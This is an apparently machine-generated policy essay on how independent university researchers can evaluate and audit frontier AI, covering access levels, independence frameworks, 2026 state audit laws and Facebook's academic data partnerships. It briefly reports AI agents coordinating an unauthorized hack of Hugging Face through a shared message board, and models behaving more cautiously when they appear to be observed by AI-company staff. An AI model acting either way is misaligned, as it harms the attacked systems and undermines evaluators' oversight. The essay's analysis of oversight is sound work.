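# Academic independence in the evaluation and auditing of frontier AI

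## Terms, kinds of access and the bodies that test frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, a filter that blocks some requests, or tools that let the model browse the web and run code. Developers are the companies that train and release the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

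Developers test their own models and publish some of the results. Outsiders, including some university researchers, test them too. University researchers have no model to sell, which is a good reason to involve them. But they also don't own the models and usually have to find someone else to pay for the computing, which causes most of the practical problems in academic testing.

### Evaluation and audit

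An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model or system does, can do or fails to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, published an evaluation in which they gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason at greater length and more critically, when the user appeared to work at an AI company.

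An auditor checks whether a developer's systems or practices meet stated criteria, which might come from a law, the company's own safety policy or a claim it has made. Suppose a developer says that a trained reviewer reads every alert from its monitoring software within a day. To check this, the auditor needs the alert log and probably a conversation with the reviewers, because prompting the model can't show whether the claim is true.

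Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. They use assessment as the umbrella term for evaluation, verification or a mixture of the two. A frontier AI audit, in their sense, combines both, covers the company as well as the model, and depends on non-public information. They grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and they think the top two are not yet feasible.

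Outside the specialist literature, writers blur the terms "evaluation" and "audit". CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a push for mandatory audits that "evaluators" would conduct, and Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a model's safety test results don't show whether the company follows its own policy, or vice versa.

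Results of either kind go out of date. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose limiting a finding to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, so an updated model would need to be examined again. This rule is demanding for frontier models because developers update them often.

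### First-party, contracted and fully external assessment

In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own product. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a common two-stage procedure in which internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then its safeguards. These teams can see more than anyone outside, but they work for a company that wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a review's scope or sign off early. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained in a talk that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves," as summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

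Anyone outside the developer who assesses its models or practices is a third-party evaluator, and third parties work in two quite different positions.

A contracted assessment is done under an agreement with the developer. The evaluator gets access that ordinary customers lack, often to an unreleased model, and accepts conditions in return. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before public release and usually under a confidentiality agreement. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, has done several such assessments and published some of its own reports separately from the developer's. Contracted evaluators are not always paid. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment, while Transluce and its staff take no fee. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish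 evaluators a company invites from those it commissions and pays, but find that the company controls the terms in both cases.

A fully external assessment involves no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service that bind every customer. The team tests the product through a paid or free account. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. The developer does not approve the research question or read the draft, but the team sees only what customers see, and the developer can close its account. This has led to interest in a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

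### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

What a tester can find out about a model depends on how much of it they can access. To illustrate the three kinds of access, suppose a university team suspects that a model gets school geography questions wrong more often in Kiswahili than in English.

Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. The team types questions into the chat window or sends them through an API, the interface by which one program makes requests of another. The team can put the same 500 questions in both languages, mark the answers and report the gap. But it can't tell whether the gap arises because the model itself is weak in Kiswahili, because the developer has added hidden instructions, or because the developer's software passes some requests to a smaller and cheaper model.

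Gray-box access adds some information or controls. The developer might show the team the hidden instructions, let it switch off the surrounding software, or hand over the model's raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its final answer. The team can then repeat the test on the bare model and see whether the gap persists. But it can't establish whether the working text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. This difficulty appears to be growing. In the Transluce experiment on user identity, older models' working text sometimes showed that they had recognized who was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

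White-box access gives evaluators the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the values the network computes from them as it handles a question. The team could look for the internal pattern that represents Nairobi, check whether it appears in both languages, then alter it and see how this affects the answers. This work is slow and the results can be hard to interpret, but it provides evidence that chat transcripts can't.

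Even full access to the weights does not show whether the developer knew about the Kiswahili gap before release, or whether anyone decided that it didn't matter. Those answers are in meeting notes and people's memories. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for instance on whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily." An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with some of the access that employees have, may be able to read documents and talk to staff as well as examine the model.

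So "more access" is too crude a demand, and it makes sense to settle the question first and then ask what access it needs. Black-box access is enough for counting wrong answers, but not for other purposes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that testing through an API alone will miss some of the large-scale risks that European law is meant to catch. With limited access, a tester may overlook an ability that a model has or overestimate a dangerous one.

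### Three parts of independence

Independence is the ability to choose questions and methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence from the developer, the funder or whoever provides access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) divide it into three parts: freedom of judgment and publication, which is the usual meaning of the word; the practical ability to run and repeat tests, which requires computing power, access to the model and people who know how to use both; and continuity, which means the evaluator still has funding and access when the next model comes out. They argue that an evaluator needs all three, and that having one does not guarantee another.

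Their opening case is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which in 2025 took part in an international exercise to test AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. The Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools dealing with phishing, impersonation and other fraud. They also put test data into Kiswahili, labeled it, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. They are credited as co-authors of the report. Kenya had a real say in the content of the tests, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues caution that this division of labor doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

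The pattern held more widely. The study examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint exercises. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. It is plausible that lacking this control limits independence, but the lack of exceptions is weak evidence because twelve projects is a small sample and the coding rests on published documents.

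A well-resourced evaluator can be fairly free in what it writes and still have little assurance of continued access. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to some restrictions on what it may publish. Its access lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. The two organizations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details.

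The parts also weaken one another. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's 2021 account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. This pressure can exist without any threat from the company, because researchers who will need its computing credits again can see the risk for themselves. This is one reason evaluators have begun to write standards for the conditions under which they work.

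### The four kinds of body that test models

*Developers* hold the models, usage logs and training records. As a result, Kalkar and colleagues write, the companies largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results.

*Private and nonprofit evaluators* include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio. Large consultancies are also entering the field. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. These bodies control their own methods, software and staff and can refuse agreements whose terms they dislike, but they depend on the developer for access to anything that isn't public.

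*Government AI institutes* are public bodies that test advanced AI or develop methods for testing it. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment tests by these two institutes found safety problems that developers dealt with before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. An institute controls its own test program and the budget its government gives it. Some public bodies also have legal powers. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to access general-purpose models, and draft rules that the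 Future of Life Institute reviewed in April 2026 specify that this access includes model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company gives its own employees.

*Universities* control their research questions, their academics' time (as far as grants and teaching allow), their ethics review and the decision to submit a paper. They seldom control a frontier model or the computing power to run one. People are harder to classify than institutions because some have more than one role. Steinhardt is a computer scientist at Berkeley and also heads Transluce, and Chiodo audits companies while holding a post at Cambridge. Independence depends on which body signs the agreement and which one pays.

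New laws are adding a legal status on top of these four kinds. An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations earn the designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. Illinois went further in July with a law that doesn't use the IVO label but will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028.

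### Why outside testing became a public issue in 2026

The immediate cause was a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In the worst known case, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days, using a message board that they shared without authorization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the case in August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI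 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research made the technical case for such access, arguing that outside evaluators had until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. The program OpenAI announced in November was narrower than its pledge. Safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that it fell well short, and Transluce, one of the participants, wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the other three participants as Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. None of the four is a university.

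## Deciding when a university should assess, and checking that it is independent

OpenAI's decision to begin its embedded program with four evaluators from outside universities may have been sensible, because academics are badly placed to do some assessments of frontier AI, though well placed to do others. A university that takes on the work may also depend on the developer more than it realizes, so its independence needs checking like any other evaluator's.

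### The case for academics

A university has no model to sell and, unlike many commercial evaluators, doesn't usually need a developer's repeat business. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that depends on contracts from AI companies has a reason to assess them favorably, even though it is formally separate from them. A tenured professor, whom the university can dismiss only for serious cause, draws the same salary whether or not the developer likes the results.

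Academics also have to publish to win jobs and promotion, so they have a strong reason to refuse an agreement that would let a company suppress a finding. Their papers normally describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. This matters because methods for testing AI are immature, and a result that only one team has obtained may not hold up. Thurnherr and colleagues count replication and room for experimental approaches among the benefits of giving grants to outside groups, including academics. They list weaker quality control and less accountability to the public as drawbacks.

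The range of expertise required also matters. Kalkar and colleagues expect evaluation teams to need interviewers, risk analysts and people who know the setting in which a system operates, as well as engineers. To test whether a system is accessible, for instance, they would want disability rights advocates and people with disabilities on the red team, and trials in homes and workplaces. A large university already employs lawyers, doctors and linguists. Involving them might also help with a problem that Kalkar and colleagues describe, which is that current evaluators share professional networks, friends and views about AI risk with the staff of the companies they test.

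### What universities do badly

Universities are slow to assess models. A project may need a grant, ethics approval and new staff before anyone runs a test, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the paper comes out. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers give outside evaluators very little time, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments every six months. When serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give more weight to speed and turn to whoever can build a test fastest, which will seldom be a university.

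Academic departments also find it harder to protect an unreleased model or a dangerous biological protocol, because they depend on visitors, shared computers and students who leave after a few years. Their engineering capacity varies greatly. SAfriSenti, a language benchmark from two Johannesburg universities, was built with university hardware and some rented computing, but it relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited its size.

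The career incentives that favor publication also discourage routine safety testing. Journals and hiring committees reward new methods and surprising results, whereas safety testing often requires running last year's test again on this year's model. Tenure protects professors, but doctoral students and postdocs do much of the testing, and some of them will want jobs at the companies whose models they test.

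A university affiliation does not rule out ties to developers either. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adan and colleagues report that OpenAI supplied free credits and that several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider, though they do not allege that this changed the results.

### The rival view: private auditors under public oversight

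Brundage and colleagues would give most auditing to private organizations, both for-profit and nonprofit. They don't trust companies to check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries, and they don't want to depend entirely on governments having enough technical skill or moving quickly enough. They would instead have the public sector help oversee the auditors, through a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards and could punish a bad auditor by withdrawing its accreditation.

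Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient one. People moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Payment is a harder problem, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until someone finds one, private auditors will have the conflict of interest that makes academics an attractive alternative.

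The argument for private auditors is strong when the work recurs every year and needs permanent staff with secure offices, but much weaker for a one-off experiment on a public model. Brundage and colleagues also allow auditors to subcontract or form consortia when they lack expertise, so a university could contribute to a private audit without running it.

### Sorting three jobs

Thurnherr and colleagues propose deciding between these bodies using eight criteria, four about the risk and four about the method. First, they identify which candidates are capable of the job. Then they choose among those candidates by speed, by independence and, where a candidate's interests differ from the public's, by whether a public body could tell if the work was bad.

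A 2024 study by Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries. Government bodies, or private bodies that the government had appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. The study also found that heavy public involvement can make a regime less efficient. Private actors are better suited to work that needs flexibility or repetition by several independent teams.

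The memo's criteria are for deciding who should develop a test. Running a test is a separate task, though the memo acknowledges that the boundary is blurry, and auditing a company is even further from the criteria's original purpose. With that caution, the criteria apply to three jobs as follows.

| Criterion | Multilingual bias study | Biosecurity test using sensitive information | Audit of internal safety practice |
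|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Native speakers, social scientists | Specialist biologists, who are scarce | People who know how safety teams work |
| Sensitive information | Little | Possibly classified | Trade secrets and security details |
| Urgency | Moderate | High | Fixed yearly deadline |
| Importance of the evaluator's incentives | Moderate | Very high | High |
| Access needed | Prompts and answers | Extensive, possibly including internals | Records and staff |
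| Cost | Low | High | High, every year |
| Skill in the method | Test design, statistics | Adversarial testing | Auditing, interviewing |
| Ease of checking the work | High | Low outside government | Low without the records |
| Best lead | University | Government institute | Publicly accredited auditor |

The bias study suits a university because another team can settle almost any doubt about it by running the same prompts. The main danger is a badly designed test. AfroBench, another Masakhane benchmark, covered 64 African languages but adapted many of its tasks from English, so a low score could reflect the adaptation as much as the model. A university with native speakers on the team can write its questions in each language instead of adapting them.

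In biosecurity, Thurnherr and colleagues' answer depends on what is being tested. Designing a test of whether a model will give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, and they assign that work to government institutes. But they warn against exaggerating how often a security clearance is necessary. Much of the relevant ability is mundane, such as helping someone troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Researchers can measure this with a human uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people complete a task. For studies that use unclassified information, they recommend that public bodies fund several third parties, which could include university biologists. So it makes sense to split the work and for universities to leave the classified part to government institutes.

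Auditing a company's internal practice suits universities least. Nobody without access to the company's records can check the auditor's work, so its reliability depends heavily on the auditor's incentives and on whether a public body can discipline the auditor. The experience Stein and colleagues describe suggests that the government should appoint or accredit the auditor, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose. Academics could still join the audit team as specialists, or study the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for public analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are, which is the kind of slow, comparative work that universities do well.

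### AEF-1: was this evaluation independent?

Once a university has agreed to do an assessment, someone should check the terms. AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues describe its requirements.

The evaluator needs enough technical access to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, to examine its internals. It would not be enough for the developer to run a fixed list of the university's prompts and send back the answers, because the evaluator couldn't follow up on anything odd.

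The university needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests. A budget for a single pass through the questions is too small, because the first results often show that some questions were ambiguous or that the interesting failures are elsewhere.

A university needs enough time to do a thorough assessment, including the weeks it takes to train students and get human markers to agree. A pre-release test may not allow for that.

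The evaluator must also have analytic autonomy, meaning that it decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. A contract clause that lets the developer edit the conclusions would violate this condition even if the evaluator had chosen every question.

Finally, the evaluator has to be transparent about its methods. This is routine for academics except where confidentiality terms prevent it.

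These conditions are demanding. Adan and colleagues looked at eight evaluations with African evaluators and found none that documented all of them, and they doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would do better. An evaluation may have met a condition without documenting it. A university could easily make this clearer by stating in each paper what access, computing, time and control it had.

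### PAAI: who controls the arrangement?

An evaluation can satisfy AEF-1 even if the team is unable to do another. Adan and colleagues built their PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework to examine the arrangement behind the evaluation.

Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how. It includes framework authority, such as deciding what counts as harm and how to score answers, and content authority, a lesser form held by someone who supplies questions or translations for someone else's framework. Infrastructure authority is control over computing, data, funding and model access. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator as having infrastructure authority if no provider can withdraw the resources at will during the funded period. Under that rule, a charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own, and credits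 from a provider count as partial control.

Access covers who is eligible for resources, how long the resources last, whether the evaluator can renew them, and what it must do in return. Adequacy covers technical rigor and fit with the place where people will use the system. Independence has the three parts described earlier and includes being able to try to break a model without risking access to it.

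The two parts of power combine into four configurations. In *extractive collaboration*, outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while local participants supply data or labor. In *dependent innovation*, evaluators design the test but rely on infrastructure that others control. In *constrained independence*, evaluators lead the design and hold at least some of the infrastructure, but lack the money or staff to do more. In *execution without design*, evaluators run tests that somebody else designed. This last configuration appeared only in joint testing by government institutes, and the EU AI Office was one example.

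The twelve African projects fell into the other three groups. Four were extractive, five dependent and three constrained. Two of the dependent cases were critiques or reviews that involved no model testing, so their classification is provisional. Three researchers coded every project separately and then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

Only two projects reached high independence, and neither was expensive. One was SAfriSenti. The other came from Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization that tested speech recognition with a Hewlett Foundation grant and used about 20 hours of processor time for one of its main experiments. Hospitals in five African countries contributed scans to a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound, which ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Ten African clinicians and researchers received co-author credit for collecting images, but none had a role in the design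 or analysis, so more powerful hardware would not have made them more independent.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between independence and control of the infrastructure is partly circular, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It still seems true that a small budget the team controls can be more useful to it than a large one that somebody else can take away. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, so even the best-placed had no lasting security. PAAI also leaves out legal protection for auditors, which can matter as much as money when a developer objects to a test.

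### Both checks on an invented project

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model gives worse advice on housing law in Spanish, Vietnamese and Tagalog than in English. The team writes 1,000 questions with help from tenants' advisers and asks each one five times in each of the four languages, because the answers vary. A full run takes 20,000 queries. The developer gives the team credits for 60,000 queries, which expire after six months, and a research account that the developer can close at any time. The developer does not ask to see the team's draft.

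The project does well on AEF-1. Open-ended queries are enough for comparing answers, although they won't explain any gap between them. The credits pay for three full runs, or for one run and substantial follow-up, and six months is reasonable. The team controls the analysis and can publish its questions, the model version and the source of its credits. If the work goes as planned, this will be a credible independent evaluation.

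PAAI gives a less reassuring result. The team has full design authority. Its infrastructure authority is partial under the stated rule for credits, yet Adan and colleagues coded three benchmarks that ran on credits, including Uhura, as having none. They coded Lelapa AI, a South African company that used cloud credits to train and test its own model, as having partial control. The difference may be that Lelapa's credits bought general-purpose computing, whereas Uhura's bought answers from a model that its provider could withdraw. The housing project looks more like Uhura, so dependent innovation is the better label, with partial independence. The team can publish what it finds this year, but it can't count on being able to test the next model and may hesitate to try anything that could look like abuse of the account.

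Replacing the credits with a grant would end the developer's control of the budget, but the developer could still close the team's paid account. The team would also need the developer to promise in writing to give notice and allow an appeal before closing it. The team could save every answer as it arrives and include a model whose weights it can download and keep, so that at least part of the study could continue whatever the developer did.

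### Whether a university could qualify under the 2026 rules

Illinois's law is the only state law passed in 2026 that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and doesn't have to test the model itself.

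The Act doesn't bar universities from serving as auditors. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A university with an AI safety group could probably meet the expertise test, but it might need an accounting firm as a partner to meet the auditing standards. Conflicts of interest could be a bigger obstacle. A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act doesn't define the phrase. The Act clearly allows an auditor's fee that doesn't depend on the result. Shares in the developer held by a university's endowment would presumably count as a financial interest, but it's unclear whether a research grant from the developer to another department would.

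The working conditions are also awkward for academics. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can insist on confidentiality, review on its own premises and limits on taking notes. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act exempts an auditor's working papers from the state's freedom of information law once they reach the two state offices that oversee it, but the exemption doesn't mention papers in the auditor's own files, so a public university would have to find another exemption to protect those. Developers may also prefer a firm with a record of meeting deadlines, because failing to have the audit done can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

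California's SB 813 is the most open to universities. Its definition of an AI auditor, in the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly includes an "academic institution," and any AI auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the application process and criteria. The statute places this deadline on the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a deadline for the auditors. The criteria must cover technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from "operational or management dependence" on the company under assessment. A team that relied on a developer's credits could have trouble meeting that last requirement. An IVO must also report each year on changes in its funding that are relevant to its independence.

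A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the audits themselves. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls or processes an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines an auditor more narrowly than SB 813 does, as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI on behalf of a third party. The definition doesn't mention academic institutions, although many universities are legally corporations and could probably register on that basis. The law doesn't appear to cover ordinary academic testing of a public model that researchers do on their own initiative.

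AB 1405 would bar auditors from evaluating their own work, so a laboratory that built a safety control for a developer couldn't later audit that control. Nobody working on an audit could seek a job with the company during the audit, which could be hard on a doctoral student close to graduating. The university also couldn't assign anyone who had held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. It would have to keep its evidence for ten years, far longer than most research grants last. Licensed accountants could satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, but universities would have no equivalent option.

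Connecticut is trying a voluntary pilot. According to the official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five "entities," a term that could include a university, though the department will decide which ones to approve. Kalkar and colleagues report that the approved bodies will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state, and that a company that passes may be able to use the result as evidence in a civil case. Academics will have a role whichever entities are approved, because the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy, part of the University of Connecticut, must evaluate the program and make recommendations.

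The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The White House announced the December 31 deadline on December 3, and few universities could negotiate such a contract in four weeks.

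## What platform data partnerships showed about independence

Academics have negotiated access to a technology company's systems before, and it took much longer than four weeks. Between 2018 and 2020, Facebook (now Meta) entered two large partnerships with university researchers to study how social media affects elections. Both produced research that would otherwise have been impossible, but both also went wrong in ways that could affect AI evaluators.

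### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed Social Science One in 2018, in the days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began when an academic sold Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) start from the premise that no company will give one researcher both full access to its data and staff and the freedom to publish without approval. Companies give that access to consultants, who need approval to publish, but not to outside academics, who don't.

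The proposed solution was to give inside knowledge of the data and freedom to publish to different people. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held and agree not to publish from it without approval. The commission would then choose questions that the data could answer and invite other academics to apply. Successful applicants would receive a particular dataset and could publish whatever they found.

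Eight foundations with very different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pooled their money to fund the research. Facebook didn't fund it, and neither the company nor the foundations had a vote on applications. If Facebook broke its promises, the commission had a duty to say so publicly. But the company kept some control. It chose the commission's co-chairs jointly with the foundations, agreed the general topic and could stop a project that threatened users' privacy, its legal position or its "competitive standing." That last ground could be broad, since a study showing that a product does harm may also help the company's competitors.

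King and Persily expected the main dataset to take two months, but it took twenty. In August 2019, Nelson (2019) reported in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that 83 scholars had only part of the data they had been told to expect, and that some couldn't complete the research they had won grants for. The foundations funding the project recommended winding it down if Facebook hadn't delivered the data by the end of September. That December, the European advisory committee of Social Science One called the data researchers had received "extremely limited in scientific value" and said that the funders had begun to withdraw.

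The full dataset arrived in February 2020 and covered 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of the people who had viewed, clicked and shared them. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that privacy law had been the biggest obstacle. Facebook sometimes argued that European rules and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analyzing data about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine.

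The two sides settled on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out what any one person did. Suppose the noise typically moves a count up or down by 40. A link with 100,000 clicks is barely affected, but one that got 50 clicks from women over 65 might appear to have 10, or 90. Such noise also tends to make the relationship between two quantities look weaker than it is. King and colleagues wrote software to correct this bias, but it couldn't recover the lost precision, and some questions about small groups could no longer be answered.

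Facebook also left out every link with fewer than about 100 public shares. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) report in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* that fake news accounted for 10% of clicks from Facebook in December 2018 in the Social Science One data, compared with 2.5% in a representative panel. The difference arose largely because people share fake news publicly more often than other links, so the cutoff made it overrepresented.

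A mistake accounted for about two-fifths of that gap. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left out of the data US users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. At least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and dozens of papers relied on it, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk, as Smith reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (2021). When Allen and colleagues reran their analysis on the corrected data, the fake news figure fell from 10% to 7%. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests that Facebook was not undermining the research on purpose, as one researcher had feared.

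The commission's job included vouching for the data, yet the error lasted for 19 months. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found it by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts. An AI evaluator should likewise check anything a developer supplies against a source that the developer didn't prepare for the study. For example, before a university receives a chatbot's usage logs, its researchers could send 200 distinctive prompts from ordinary accounts and then count how many appear in the logs. The delays are a reason to also get a small sample of the data in its final form before hiring anyone to analyze it.

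### The 2020 election studies

The second partnership began in early 2020 and planned 17 papers on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. This time the academics, most of whom studied American politics and already had links to Social Science One, worked directly with Meta's researchers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence."

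Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was responsible for checking the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership. He observed the project for three years, attended more than 500 hours of meetings and held 41 interviews with the team. His interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, shows that control was more divided than Meta's phrase suggests.

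The outside academics controlled the design of the studies, but Meta limited what they could try. They could switch off existing features or change how the feed sorted posts. When some of them proposed new features that might reduce polarization, Meta refused. It could also veto work on privacy or legal grounds.

Meta held the raw data. The academics could have seen it by becoming temporary employees, which is common in such collaborations, but they wanted no financial tie to the company. So they checked code and watched by screen share while Meta's staff ran the analyses. Embedded AI evaluators face a similar choice, since the arrangements that give them the most access to the evidence may also make them look like staff.

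Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Wagner points out that researchers at poorer universities couldn't have afforded to refuse Meta's money, because the team needed its own research assistants and public relations firm. The academics made the final decisions about the papers, and Meta had no right to approve them before publication.

In one of the first papers, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people stop using the feed algorithm. From late September to late December 2020, they studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform, randomly assigning some to a feed that showed the newest posts first while the rest kept the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and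 more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. But after three months, their political knowledge, polarization and other main attitudes had not changed significantly.

### Independence by permission

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission." Two episodes help explain why.

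One team wanted data on which users followed which, but Meta wouldn't provide it. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, one of the academics expressed regret about the missing data, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have used network data after all. Another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

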